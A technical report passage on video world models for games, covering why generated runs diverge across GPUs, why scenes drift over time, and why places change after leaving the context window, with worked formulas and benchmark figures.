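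A script that presses the keys at exactly the same clock times would not fully remove the differences between runs. Li and Chen found that the time needed for each generation step varied 2.3 times as much between runs as within a run, so the same key press can fall into different chunks. Using the same seed doesn't prevent this, because an affected chunk gets the same noise but combines it with a different input.

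A server can also be designed to change the calculation when it is busy. When a session falls behind, Li and Chen's scheduler can reduce the denoising from three steps to two, which cuts the time for a chunk by a quarter. The player gets the chunk on time, but the picture differs from the one that three steps would have produced.

### How two runs come apart

A difference of a few millionths would not matter if the model generated each chunk independently. But each chunk goes back into the context window, so the next one starts from slightly different frames in the two runs. If the difference grows by a constant proportion *g* with every frame, then after *n* frames it is

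*d*ₙ = *d*₀ · (1 + *g*)ⁿ

Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a starting difference of 0.000001 grows by 10 per cent per frame, a rate invented for this example. The difference reaches 0.1, which is easy to see, after about 121 frames, or five seconds at 24 frames per second. Using more precise arithmetic to make the starting difference a thousand times smaller would delay this by only about three seconds.

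The formula describes the distance between two runs, both of which may look fine. Errors that build up within a single run are a separate problem.

Sundar and colleagues measured this divergence by running their driving model with the same weights and seeds on different GPUs. In the first half-second chunk, the average pixel value of matching frames differed by 0.43. By the eighth chunk, four seconds into the video, the difference was 13.08, about 30 times as large. If the difference grew steadily, it grew by about 4 per cent per frame, less than half the rate in the illustration. At that rate, a difference of a millionth would take nearly 12 seconds to reach a tenth. Average pixel values are a crude measure, since two frames can be equally bright but show different things.

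The content of their videos changed as well. In a test where the command was to stand still, they counted how many of 64 areas of the picture showed movement that did not come from the camera. On the second GPU, the count fell from 19 to one in one scene and from nine to none in another. The measured camera movement was almost the same on both GPUs. A player's own motion could therefore repeat well on new hardware even if the movement of other things in the scene does not.

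Li and Chen found no such growth in Matrix-Game 2.0. They compared two pairs of GPU designs, using three seeds for each pair. The cached values differed from the first chunk onwards, but the decoded video stayed very close in all six comparisons. Over 174 chunks, the median similarity was 61 decibels and the minimum was 43; they treat 30 as the lowest acceptable value. These figures exclude the first chunk of each run, which scored only 6 to 14 decibels and which they treated as a start-up effect.

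It isn't clear why the two models behave so differently, but another of Li and Chen's experiments shows that the feedback loop can remove a difference as well as enlarge it. With every chunk, Matrix-Game 2.0 overwrites half of its cached window before reading that half. When Li and Chen flipped single bits in the cache, none of the 12 flips in the half about to be overwritten ever became visible. In the other half, all eight flips that changed a number's sign or exponent showed up in the next chunk. Larger disturbances, about the size of lossy compression errors, ruined the match altogether. So assuming that differences grow at a constant rate is at best a useful first approximation.

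A near tie between two possible continuations may matter more than the growth rate. In the Feynman example, the outputs were identical for 102 tokens, and then a rounding difference changed which of two almost equally likely words the model picked. A video model is in a similar position when a player turns into an unseen corridor. A tiny difference could plausibly produce a different room, and once that room is in the context window, the two runs are unlikely to come back together. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

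### What repeatability costs

The easiest remedy is to record more than the seed. Reproducing a run also requires the chunk in which each input took effect, the number of denoising steps, and the exact versions of the model and its software. For a system that combines a video model with ordinary code, *State World Models* adds the reference clips, the sampled frames, and every observation from the video that changed the state. Apart from the clips and frames, this is very little data. A developer could use the full record to reproduce a reported fault on the same type of hardware.

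The effect of batching disappears if the server processes each request alone. In tests by Conde and colleagues, this made every model repeatable on a given GPU. It normally wastes capacity, but a service that already gives each player a separate GPU would waste no more than it does now. Li and Chen got exact matches between GPUs of the same design without special kernels or any loss of speed.

Services that do use batches need another solution, such as batch-invariant kernels, which split every sum in the same way regardless of the batch. These kernels are slower, though the evidence on how much slower comes from language models so far. In Thinking Machines Lab's first version, matrix multiplication was about 20 per cent slower, and a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output forced its whole batch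 onto the slower kernels, reducing the server's throughput by 56 per cent.

How much batch-invariant kernels slow a model down seems to depend largely on how much work goes into the kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes batch-invariant kernels with a negligible slowdown during text generation. When Bao and colleagues added a test for batch invariance to programs that write kernels automatically, the resulting kernels kept 91.8 per cent of their speed advantage.

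Other designs use ordinary kernels for most of the computation. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape so that these kernels always split the sums in the same way. *LLM-42* generates text quickly, checks it against a repeatable calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. Going back would be harder in interactive video, because the player may already have seen and reacted to the frames. For image models, Conde and colleagues call batch-invariant execution an open problem.

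Repeating a run exactly on a different type of GPU requires computing every sum in a fixed order and using arithmetic that follows a published standard. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that meet both conditions for the linear layers, which do most of a language model's calculations. The results were identical on all three GPU designs. The kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that makes differences rare but still possible. However, they do not use the GPU's fast matrix circuits, and they do not cover other parts of the model, such as attention.

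Copying the state of a session in progress can be easier than recalculating it. Li and Chen moved the 1.67-gigabyte cache of a running Matrix-Game session between two GPUs in the same machine in 18.8 milliseconds, and the video continued exactly as it would have without the move. Rerunning the recorded inputs takes longer as the session gets longer, while the time to copy the state stays the same.

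None of these methods makes the generated world more consistent, and many faults don't come from an unlucky draw of noise. *StrideWorld* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, ran each of 14 models on the same 240 routes under three seeds. The models' ranking hardly changed between seeds, and many of the failures recurred. One model, EVOKE, stalled on 22 to 29 routes under both seeds of a pair, compared with the 10 to 12 expected if stalls were unrelated to the route.

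The output is also repeatable only if the whole series of inputs is exactly the same. If a player takes one extra step to the left on the way to a door, the model receives different frames, and the same noise can produce a different door. In a conventional game, the player would find the same door either way.

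## Why does a scene degrade while the player is still watching it?

Drift happens within a single run, so the player can watch it. *LongForcing* (2026) lists symptoms including shifts in position and colour, growing blur and noise, and actions that no longer have a consistent effect. *ABot-World-0* (2026) also lists changes in characters' identity and motion that slows until the video becomes a still image.

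The usual training method, called teacher forcing, gives the model recorded frames as context and trains it to predict what comes next. During play, the recorded frames soon run out, and the model must continue from frames it generated itself. These contain small errors that were absent from the training context, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) argues that better data and longer training are not enough to remove it, because the model still never trains on context that contains such errors.

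### How small errors add up

Let *e*(*t*) be the difference between generated frame *t* and the frame that the real game would have shown after the same inputs. If the network received the true frame *t* as context, its next frame would still be slightly wrong, by at most ε. (This letter stood for random noise earlier in the report, but here it is the size of an error.) In fact the network receives the generated frame, and the error in that frame shifts the prediction by at most *L*·*e*(*t*), where *L* says how much of an old error carries forward. Together, these give

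*e*(*t*+1) ≤ *L*·*e*(*t*) + ε

Starting from a perfect frame and applying this *n* times gives

*e*(*n*) ≤ ε·(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose ε is 0.001, far too small to see when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table shows the largest error the bound allows at 24 frames per second.

| *L* | 24 frames (1 second) | 120 frames (5 seconds) | 240 frames (10 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 5.7 |
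| 1 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.046 | just under 0.05 |

With *L* = 1.02, the bound passes 1 after 154 frames and no longer rules out any picture. With *L* = 1, the errors add up. With *L* = 0.98, each step removes 2 per cent of the old error, so the total never exceeds 0.05, the level at which the network removes as much error per frame as it adds.

Halving ε, the error on clean context, would only halve the numbers in the table, whereas *L* determines whether the error stays bounded. Teacher forcing reduces ε but does not directly reduce *L*. Most of the remedies below can be understood as ways to reduce *L*.

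*Clean Forcing* (2026) states that the cumulative error over *K* chunks grows in proportion to *K*²ε. This fits the case *L* = 1, where the chunk errors are ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, which add up to about *K*²ε/2.

The bound is a worst case, and real errors might partly cancel. However, *LongForcing* found that late errors tend to point the same way, with particular components of the latent frames moving steadily up or down. For example, a picture might turn slightly more orange with every chunk. The single number *e*(*t*) gives the size of such a shift but not its direction.

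*L* isn't really constant either. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists hidden facts, branching futures and sudden changes as reasons why long rollouts are fragile. In a game like Rocket League, an error of a few centimetres in a car's position hardly matters on an empty pitch, but near the ball it can determine whether the car hits it.

The bound also assumes there is one correct next frame. When a player turns a corner for the first time, the model may draw a plausible room that differs from the one in the original game. That counts as a huge error by this measure, though the player would see nothing wrong.

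### GameNGen and its damaged context frames

GameNGen, a model of DOOM, was an early demonstration that training could largely prevent visible decay. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) first trained a separate program to play DOOM by trial and error. They recorded its games from the first random attempts onwards so that the data would cover different levels of skill. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, on 70 million examples from these recordings to predict the next frame from the previous 64 frames and key presses. The model ran at 20 frames per second on a single Google TPU chip, with four denoising steps per frame.

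With plain teacher forcing, the picture decayed quickly after 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still. To counter this, the researchers deliberately corrupted the context frames during training, a method called noise augmentation. For each example, the program added a random level of noise to the recorded context and gave the network that level as an input. The network still had to predict the clean next frame, so it learned to use the content of earlier frames without copying their flaws. Noise could also be added during play, but quality improved greatly even without it.

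To measure the effect of noise augmentation, Valevski and colleagues trained a second model without the damaged frames. Both models then continued 512 recorded sequences for 64 frames, using their own output as input. The second model deteriorated rapidly after 10 to 20 frames, or half a second to a second of play, and the standard model did not.

"Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines" reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.43 decibels as its main image-quality result, about the same as a heavily compressed JPEG. The model predicted each frame from recorded history, so this score reflects the per-frame error ε and not drift. When the model ran on its own output, its frames gradually stopped matching the recording, mostly because the player moved at slightly different speeds in the two versions. The content and image quality remained similar to the real game.

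Ten people watched short clips of the simulation beside clips of the real game and tried to pick the real one. They were right 58 per cent of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60 per cent with 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would give.

This is good evidence that the picture did not visibly decay. It is much weaker evidence that the game world stayed consistent, because a three-second clip can't show whether a monster killed a minute earlier has come back. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often recognise the real game after a few seconds of play.

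The 64 frames of history cover just over three seconds. A longer window of the same kind would probably not have helped much. In a comparison of shorter training runs, going from one frame of history to two raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 20.94 to 22.03 decibels, but going from four to 64 raised it only from 22.26 to 22.36. Health and ammunition counts persisted for much longer than three seconds because DOOM displays them on screen.

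### A separate noise level for every frame

GameNGen treats the context and the frame to be predicted differently. Diffusion Forcing, another method from 2024, removes this distinction. During training, each latent frame of a recorded clip gets its own randomly drawn noise level, so one frame may be almost clean and the next almost pure noise. The network then predicts the direction from noise to picture for all the frames at once. Since it restores each frame and also uses it as context for later ones, the network learns to continue from context of any quality.

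Hu and colleagues trained MIRA this way on short clips. They compared the statistics of its generated video with those of real play and found that quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period they measured. In practice, some sessions ran for hours without collapsing.

Diffusion Forcing is only one reason for this. The researchers also found that drift depends heavily on how the model represents its frames. A version that generated pixels directly degraded into warped texture within a second. Latent frames based on a pretrained image network were far more stable over long rollouts than those from a network trained from scratch, although the network trained from scratch reproduced real frames more sharply. Rocket League is also a favourable case because all the training matches took place in just three arenas.

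Results for more general video are worse. In *Cycle-World*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested SkyReels-V2, a text-to-video model that uses Diffusion Forcing, on VBench, a benchmark of picture quality and agreement with the prompt. The model's total score fell from 82.67 for five-second videos to 70.47 for one-minute videos.

Diffusion Forcing takes little compute because it needs only recorded clips and random noise, but *WALL-SS* (2026) points out that the model never trains directly on the errors of its own rollouts. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel and largely averages out, whereas a slow colour shift affects the whole picture in the same way. Noise also hides fine detail, so enough of it to mask an error would presumably also mask a small but genuine feature of the scene.

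### Training on the model's own output

Self Forcing, introduced in 2025, makes training resemble actual use. The model generates video in chunks, each based on the earlier chunks stored in the KV cache. No recording shows what should follow these generated chunks, so the program has no correct frame to compare the output with. It adds noise to the generated video and uses two other networks to predict how to remove it. One network's prediction points towards real video, and the other's towards the model's own typical output. The program uses the difference between the two predictions to update the model.

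Su and colleagues compared several models trained on their own output, again using VBench. The table includes SkyReels-V2 for comparison.

| Model | Context during training | Score at 5 seconds | Score at 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyReels-V2 | Recorded frames with separate noise levels | 82.67 | 70.47 |
| Self Forcing | Its own output | 84.31 | 71.86 |
| Rolling Forcing | Its own output, in a moving window | 81.22 | 79.31 |
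| LongLive | Its own output, in long rollouts | 83.72 | 82.62 |
| Cycle-World | Its own output, with a check in reverse | 84.36 | 82.88 |

Self Forcing started well but lost as much over a minute as SkyReels-V2. Its prompt-agreement score fell the most, from 81.28 to 50.51, while picture quality fell from 85.07 to 77.20. LongLive lost only about one point in total. These models follow a text prompt, not key presses, so the scores don't measure how well they would respond to a player.

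*LongForcing* offers a simple explanation for the difference. Suppose training rollouts last *H*₁ frames, a session lasts *H*₂ frames, and drift first becomes visible at frame *T*. The training then misses a share of failures equal to

Pr(*H*₁ < *T* ≤ *H*₂)

If a model's video usually starts to turn orange after 20 seconds, five-second training rollouts will contain almost no orange frames, so training won't discourage them. Longer rollouts include these failures, but they don't guarantee that the model learns to avoid them.

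Methods like Self Forcing require a great deal of computing, according to *SurgVista* (2026), which applies world models to surgery. They generate a rollout of several steps in every training iteration, and they also need a compute-heavy conversion from a model that processes a whole clip at once to one that works forwards in time. Error recycling, which needs less computing, collects a model's past errors and adds them to clean frames. But these errors come from other videos or older versions of the model, so they poorly match the mistakes the current version would make.

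Drift has causes other than exposure bias. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites cases of colour shift and blur in models whose training had removed that bias. *ABot-World-0* reports that drift persists over long periods even after such training, and attributes this to the resources needed to process the full history at every step.

### Rewards and return trips

Reinforcement learning can train a model for qualities that are easier to score than to demonstrate. *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to WorldPlay, an open interactive world model. The model first generates a stretch of video from a series of actions, and then 16 versions of the next clip. One program estimates the camera's path in each version and checks it against the player's input, and another scores the picture. Training then makes high-scoring versions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Since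 every clip continues from generated video, the model is also trained on its own errors.

In 381-frame rollouts, the model's accuracy on combined actions, such as moving forwards while turning, rose from about 20 to 55 per cent. Both rewards were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only picture quality, the model produced attractive but static scenes, and its accuracy on simple actions fell from 64 to 36 per cent. Training took three days on 64 GPUs.

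Neither reward penalises drift directly, because Wang and colleagues had no reliable way to measure it. They report that heavy training of this kind degrades the quality of long videos, so they used fewer training rounds and smaller adjustments.

Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCycle*, found a way to measure some of the drift without recorded answers. Nobody knows exactly what a generated world should look like after an arbitrary series of actions. But if the player walks forwards and turns left, then turns right and walks backwards by the same amounts, the camera should be back where it started. For a path of *m* actions followed by their reverse, frame *i* should match frame 2*m* − *i*. The reward is

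*R* = (1/(*m*+1)) · Σ exp[−α·*d*(*o*ᵢ, *o*₂ₘ₋ᵢ)]

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *m*, *d* is the average distance between matching points in the two frames, and α sets how strictly the reward punishes a mismatch. Comparing every pair, and not only the first and last frames, helps to locate where the path goes wrong. Later in training, the model repeats the trip up to eight times, and a second reward compares the repetitions.

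In trips of 381 frames, the error on return (0 is a perfect return) fell from 0.302 for WorldPlay to 0.163. In short trips of 125 frames, the mismatch between outward and return frames was 44 per cent lower than for the WorldCompass version. Training took three days on eight GPUs.

The improvement weakens on trips longer than the training rollouts, which were at most 256 frames. The error on return rose from 0.038 for trips of 253 frames to 0.163 for trips of 381 frames. A model can also get a perfect score for returning by not moving, so Gu and colleagues kept a separate reward for following actions. Even so, their model carried out only 9.5 per cent of actions correctly in the longest trips, compared with 7.3 per cent for WorldPlay. Wang and colleagues had measured 64 per cent for WorldPlay on simple actions over the same number of frames. It isn't clear why the two tests differ so much,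 but a low error on return means little if the model fails to carry out most actions.

This method also works only for actions that can be undone. Walking backwards reverses walking forwards, but no key press takes back a shot.

Cycle-World runs the check in reverse time instead. A second network tries to reconstruct each chunk from the one after it, and training penalises the difference. If a character vanishes for no reason, the later chunk contains too little information to bring the character back, so the penalty is large. Su and colleagues derive a bound with the same form as the one above:

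*e*(*n*) ≤ *C*·(*d*(*n*) + *e*(*n*−1) + ε′)

Here *d*(*n*) is the reconstruction difference, ε′ is the reverse network's error, and *C* plays the same role as *L*. The training reduces *d*(*n*), the part added anew with each chunk, but the proof gives no reason to expect a smaller *C*. The proof also assumes that the present contains enough information to recover the recent past, which is doubtful in games because different events can easily lead to the same picture.

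The reverse check raised a physical plausibility score for five-second videos from 61.94 to 69.40, but for one-minute videos the overall VBench score was only 0.26 points above LongLive's. Part of the method also runs during generation, repeatedly adjusting a chunk before storing it, and an interactive model has little time for the extra computation.

### A stable picture of the wrong world

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that no existing method eliminates accumulating errors. Even without them, a model could still be wrong about the game. GameNGen's picture stayed stable for minutes, but firing repeatedly could make an enemy appear from nowhere. In the recordings, the player usually fired when enemies were present, so the model learned to associate shots with enemies. It also seemed to use the ammunition and health displays to estimate whether the enemies in an area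 were already dead.

Li and colleagues trace such errors to the lack of a separate game state, which leaves the model to learn the rules as correlations between pixels. Noise augmentation doesn't help because the unwanted enemy is drawn correctly and looks like those in the training data. Training on the model's own output doesn't help either if that output is scored only on how closely it resembles real video.

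Better picture quality doesn't imply a more accurate world. In the 125-frame trips, Lingbot World v2, the largest model Gu and colleagues tested, scored highest for picture quality. It was also the worst at returning to its starting point, with an error of 0.198 compared with 0.026 for WorldCycle. Even a perfect return would show only that the pictures match. Details they don't show, such as whether a door is locked, could still have changed.

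## Why does a place change after the player looks away?

A place can change after it leaves the screen even if the model makes no errors. A model with no separate world state can use only its context window and what it learned in training. Once the last frame of a place has dropped out of the window, the model generates the place again as if for the first time. Better training can reduce the small errors that cause drift in a scene on screen, but even a perfectly trained model would have to generate the forgotten place anew.

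### Drawing the same place twice

The screen shows only part of the world at any moment, which is called partial observability. The model has to infer the rest from the history *h*ₜ, meaning all the observations and actions so far. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, describes the ideal summary of that history as a belief state, *p*(*s*ₜ | *h*ₜ), which gives the probability of every possible world state *s*ₜ given *h*ₜ.

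A video model has less to work with. Its history consists of the frames *W* that are still in the window and the older frames *E* that have dropped out. Leaving aside any text prompt, the probability of the next frame is

*p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *W*, *a*ₜ) = Σ *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *E*, *W*, *a*ₜ) · *p*(*E* | *W*, *a*ₜ)

where the sum runs over every past *E* that could have led to the current window. With the actual past available, only one term of the sum would count, and it might leave very little open. Without it, the model has to average over all the possible pasts, and the resulting range of next frames is usually much wider.

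Suppose the player passed an oak door half a minute ago and is now turning back towards it. The window no longer contains the frames that showed the door, which would have made an oak door almost certain. It contains only a stone corridor, and in the training videos, 70 per cent of the doors in such corridors were oak and 30 per cent were steel. The probability of an oak door is therefore 0.7. That is the correct probability given the remaining frames, so a better model would calculate the same one. The program then picks one of the doors at random, as it did on the first visit.

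Two independent draws agree if both give oak or both give steel:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The door therefore stays the same 58 per cent of the time. If the room has ten such details, all ten match in only 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent, of cases. On average, about six of the ten match, so the room looks familiar but wrong. Even with odds of 95 to 5, where each detail matches 90.5 per cent of the time, all ten match only 37 per cent of the time.

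Real details are correlated. Castle doors, for example, tend to come with castle windows. If a single choice between a castle and a warehouse determined all ten details, they would all agree 58 per cent of the time. Most rooms probably fall between that case and full independence.

The chance that a place changes also depends on how well the model learned it in training. GameNGen has only about three seconds of history, but Valevski and colleagues note that it learns to infer the player's location from the current view. The layout of DOOM's levels never changes, so the model can learn it in training. A model that invents a new world has no learned layout to use.

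In *Memorizon*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a place stays the same when the camera returns to it. They calculated the similarity between frames from two visits to the same camera position, then subtracted the similarity between frames that were equally far apart in time but showed different views. One version of their model could use only the first frame and a short window of recent ones. In rendered scenes that were not in its training data, frames from the two visits had a correlation of 0.31, only 0.05 higher than the correlation of about 0.26 between frames showing different views. For five of the six published models they tested, the difference was at most 0.09, although these models followed the camera path less accurately, which may explain part of the result.

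### Why the same seed does not bring the place back

The space game Elite can rebuild a star system because it uses the same seed for that system every time. In a video model, the noise depends on when in the session a chunk is generated. If the door first appears in chunk 10 and comes back into view in chunk 70, the program has moved 60 chunks further along its sequence of pseudo-random numbers, so it uses different noise.

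Reusing the noise from chunk 10 would not solve the problem. Each number in the noise affects a position on the screen, and the door may now be at a different position. The window has also changed, since it now shows the walk back instead of the walk there.

In *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the history affects a model's output when the seed stays the same. They recorded camera trips through scenes built in Unreal Engine, so they knew what each place should look like on return. Six models then generated the last part of 48 trips from either the whole recorded history, its last two seconds or only its last frame. The weights, seed and camera commands were the same in all three conditions. The table shows how closely the content of the final picture matched the recording, where 1 is a perfect match.

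| Model | Whole history | Last two seconds | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.764 | 0.606 | 0.587 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.609 | 0.483 | 0.376 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.834 | 0.557 | 0.561 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.676 | 0.488 | 0.450 |
| SANA-WM Streaming | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.320 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.534 | 0.599 |

Cutting the history to two seconds, the length of MIRA's window, clearly reduced the match for five of the six models. SANA-WM did poorly even with the whole history. For Matrix-Game 3 and Zing-World, two seconds of video worked no better than a single frame.

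Si and colleagues showed the effect more directly in a smaller experiment on one trip. They masked the part of the early frames that showed what the camera would later return to. In that region, the match fell from 0.70 to 0.58 for HY-WorldPlay and from 0.79 to −0.03 for Matrix-Game 3.5. Masking an equally large area elsewhere hardly changed either score, so the models had been using the earlier view of the place to redraw it.

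### Oasis and the generated Quake II

Many people first saw this effect in a version of Minecraft that the AI company Decart and the chip designer Etched put online in October 2024. Their *Oasis* (2024) describes a model that generates 20 frames per second, one at a time, without a game engine. *WorldPack* (2025) evaluated the downloadable version with a context window of 32 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. The online demo used a larger version, whose context window may have been different.

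As the formula predicts, Willison got new worlds by looking at the sky. After a second or two, the window contains little except sky, and almost any landscape could lie beneath it. When the player looks down again, the model samples one of these landscapes.

Players soon began doing this on purpose. In press coverage reprinted in ISPR's *Minecraft AI may represent the future of real-time video generation* (2024), Robert Wachen of Etched said that people were trying to teleport into different worlds and finish the game as fast as possible. He called this one of the main reasons the demo went viral. Some players ended up in a dark moonscape resembling The End, where Minecraft's final boss lives. Building something lasting was harder because, as PC Gamer's *AI-generated Minecraft unveiled, showcasing AI's unlimited ability to copy things but worse* pointed out, Oasis stores no data from the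 player's world and loses track of what the player has done.

Decart and Etched listed limited memory and imprecise control of the inventory among the model's weaknesses, and expected larger models and datasets to fix most of them. They seem unlikely to fix memory unless the window also grows. A larger network might estimate the 0.7 in the door example more accurately, but it would still lack the frames that showed which door the player had seen.

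Microsoft released a playable imitation of the shooter Quake II in 2025. According to Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments*, the model behind it had a context of nine frames at ten frames per second, or 0.9 seconds. Players could make an enemy disappear, or a new one appear, by looking at the floor for a second. Looking up at the sky and back down could move them to another part of the map.

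This model had learned only one part of one level, from a week of recorded play. That probably explains why players who looked at the sky landed elsewhere on the same map, whereas in Oasis they landed in a new world. The layout was the same in every recording, so the model could learn it, but whether a particular enemy was still alive depended on the current session.

The Quake II model also shows that diffusion isn't the cause, because it doesn't use diffusion and its short window had the same effect as Oasis's. It predicts all 576 tokens of a picture at once, then masks some of them and predicts those again. Things can also be added to a world through the window. When researchers pasted an object into the context frames of a similar model, it stayed in the scene and players could interact with it.

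More recent models still have this problem. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) shows a scene in which new trees appear after the camera turns away and back. Decart's Oasis 3, a driving model, can run for hours. *Decart's new world model can simulate hours of photorealistic driving* (2026) describes a test that began on a convincing New York street, but the surroundings looked more and more like any Western city as the drive went on. This could be partly drift, but we would also expect it once the early frames are gone and the model falls back on the average street in its training data.

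### Why the window is so short

A longer window needs a lot of memory. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Game 4.0*, give enough detail about their video model to calculate how much. The model divides each latent frame into 405 patches, or tokens. For every token, each of the network's 30 layers stores a key and a value in the KV cache, and each of these is a list of 3,072 numbers. At two bytes per number, one latent frame takes up

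405 × 30 × 3,072 × 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 149 megabytes

A latent frame represents four video frames, so a minute of video at 24 frames per second has 360 latent frames. Storing their keys and values at two bytes per number would take about 54 gigabytes, but Matrix-Game 4.0 is designed for a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes. Using one byte per number would reduce the total to 27 gigabytes, which still would not fit beside the rest of the model. Matrix-Game 4.0 keeps only the latest 20 latent frames and a few older reference frames. The latest 20 take up about three gigabytes at two bytes per number and cover 3.3 seconds of video.

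A longer window also increases computing time, because the network compares each token of a new latent frame with every token in the cache. Extending the window from 20 latent frames to a full minute would require about 17 times as many comparisons. The model already takes 48 of the 67 milliseconds available for each latent frame at the system's full speed of 60 frames per second.

If the model kept every frame, the total number of comparisons would grow with the square of the session's length. *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this quadratic growth as the main reason world models keep so few frames.

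Training has a similar problem, because a model can learn to redraw a place correctly only from examples that show the place twice. In Liao and colleagues' data, the shortest real return to a place took 13.25 seconds, so ten-second training clips contained none. Clips of 30 seconds need about three times as much memory for intermediate results as ten-second ones, and only 3.8 per cent of them included a return.

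A longer window may not help even when there is enough compute to run it. When Liao and colleagues extended their model's short window to the full ten seconds, the correlation between visits rose from 0.31 to 0.36 in unfamiliar rendered scenes. But in worlds that started from photographs found on the web, it fell from 0.18 to 0.13, with a drop under all five random seeds. Their explanation is that the model generated nearly all the frames in the window, and each has drifted slightly from the original photograph, so a longer window gives the model more drifted frames to copy. This is one reason many newer designs select or compress old frames instead of keeping all of them.

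### Facts that no frame showed

A perfect record of earlier frames would show whether the door was oak or steel, but it would not directly reveal facts that never appeared on screen. Many games, for example, show health and stamina only for the player's own character, if at all.

| Fact | What the earlier frames show | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| The door is made of oak | The door itself | The old frame |
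| The door is locked | A failed attempt to open it | The frames of the attempt, and the rule that locks stay locked |
| A monster has one hit left | The earlier hits, but no health bar | Every hit, and a correct count |
| The key is in the third chest | Three closed chests | Nothing in the frames can help |

The toy monster from the DOOM example has 20 health and loses 10 with each hit. Suppose it has no health bar and a wound leaves no mark. While the frame showing the first hit is still in the window, a model could in principle predict that the next hit should kill the monster. Once that frame has dropped out, a wounded monster and a healthy one look the same. If half the monsters in similar training scenes were already wounded, the next hit kills half the time, whether or not the player has already hit this monster.

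The chests are a less obvious case. A conventional game sets the key's location before the player arrives, but in a generated world it is not set until a chest opens. If the model draws the contents of each of the three chests separately, with a one-in-three chance of a key, exactly one chest contains a key in 44 per cent of runs. There is no key in 30 per cent of runs, and there are two or three in 26 per cent.

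A model that kept the frames of the opened chests could avoid this by leaving the other chests empty once the key had turned up. The player could then never tell that the key had no fixed place, and only a designer who had wanted it in the third chest would notice. Kim restates a standard theoretical result that supports this. An exact belief state and known rules are enough to predict everything the player could observe, even though some of the world state remains uncertain.

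Current models are far from this ideal, which would require them to apply the rules to everything that had happened so far. Microsoft Research reports that the Quake II model could not count reliably. It sometimes got the damage in fights wrong, and also the health value, even though that number was on screen. Training on video probably teaches a model little about a hidden lock, because a corridor looks the same whether its door is locked or not. The lock affects the training error only in the rare frames where somebody tries the handle.

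## How far does a memory of earlier frames keep a place the same?

A video world model can redraw a place correctly without keeping the whole session in its context window, as long as the window contains the right information when the camera returns. Designers have tried compressing older frames, carrying forward a running summary, and storing frames outside the window until the model needs them. All of these methods store frames or data computed from them, so they are much better suited to preserving how a place looks, such as a door's oak surface, than facts the frames may not show, such as whether the door is locked.

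### Compressing or summarising the past

Compression gives older frames fewer tokens. Matrix-Game 4.0, for example, normally uses 405 tokens for each latent frame. Suppose the newest latent frame kept all 405 and each older one had half as many as the frame after it. The total would be

405 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) < 810

A history of any length would then use fewer tokens than two full frames. But the tenth frame back would have less than one token, even though it is less than two seconds old at six latent frames per second. A practical design has to shrink frames more slowly or merge several old ones. As frames shrink, broad features such as the layout of a room last longest, while a door handle may disappear early.

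*AlayaWorld* (2026), a technical report from Alaya Lab, describes a world model that compresses only the very recent past. Before each new chunk of video, a small network condenses the last six latent frames into a short list of tokens. The model also receives the newest latent frame at full resolution so the video continues smoothly. A separate store holds information about places seen earlier.

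A running summary, the approach of state-space models, works differently. The program keeps a list of numbers *m* of fixed length and updates it with every new frame *x*:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *A*·*m*ₜ + *B*·*x*ₜ

*A* sets how much of the old summary remains, and *B* sets how strongly the new frame is weighted. If *A* is a single number, a frame from *k* steps ago still has *A*ᵏ of its original weight. After a minute, or 360 latent frames, that is 2.7 per cent for *A* = 0.99 and 70 per cent for *A* = 0.999. More recent state-space models compute *A* from the current input, so they can keep some information for longer.

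The summary stays the same size however long the session lasts, so the computation per frame never increases, but details of new rooms eventually replace those of old ones. A summary could in principle hold facts that no single frame shows, such as how often the player has hit a monster, though training on video does little to teach the network to store them.

### How a program finds the right old frames

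Retrieval keeps old frames in storage, where they don't add to the computation attention requires. It puts a few of them into the context window when they become relevant. WorldMem and Context as Memory introduced early forms of this for interactive video in 2025. WorldMem stores each frame with its camera position and a timestamp. Context as Memory selects frames whose field of view overlaps with that of the new frame, and several later systems do the same.

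Suppose the player passed the oak door a minute ago and now turns back towards it. The program first uses the player's inputs to calculate the new camera pose, meaning the camera's position and direction. The pose determines the viewing volume, the roughly pyramid-shaped region of space that the camera covers. For each stored frame *j*, the program then calculates how much of the new volume *V*ᵢ the old camera also covered:

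*s*(*i*, *j*) = Vol(*V*ᵢ ∩ *V*ⱼ) / Vol(*V*ᵢ)

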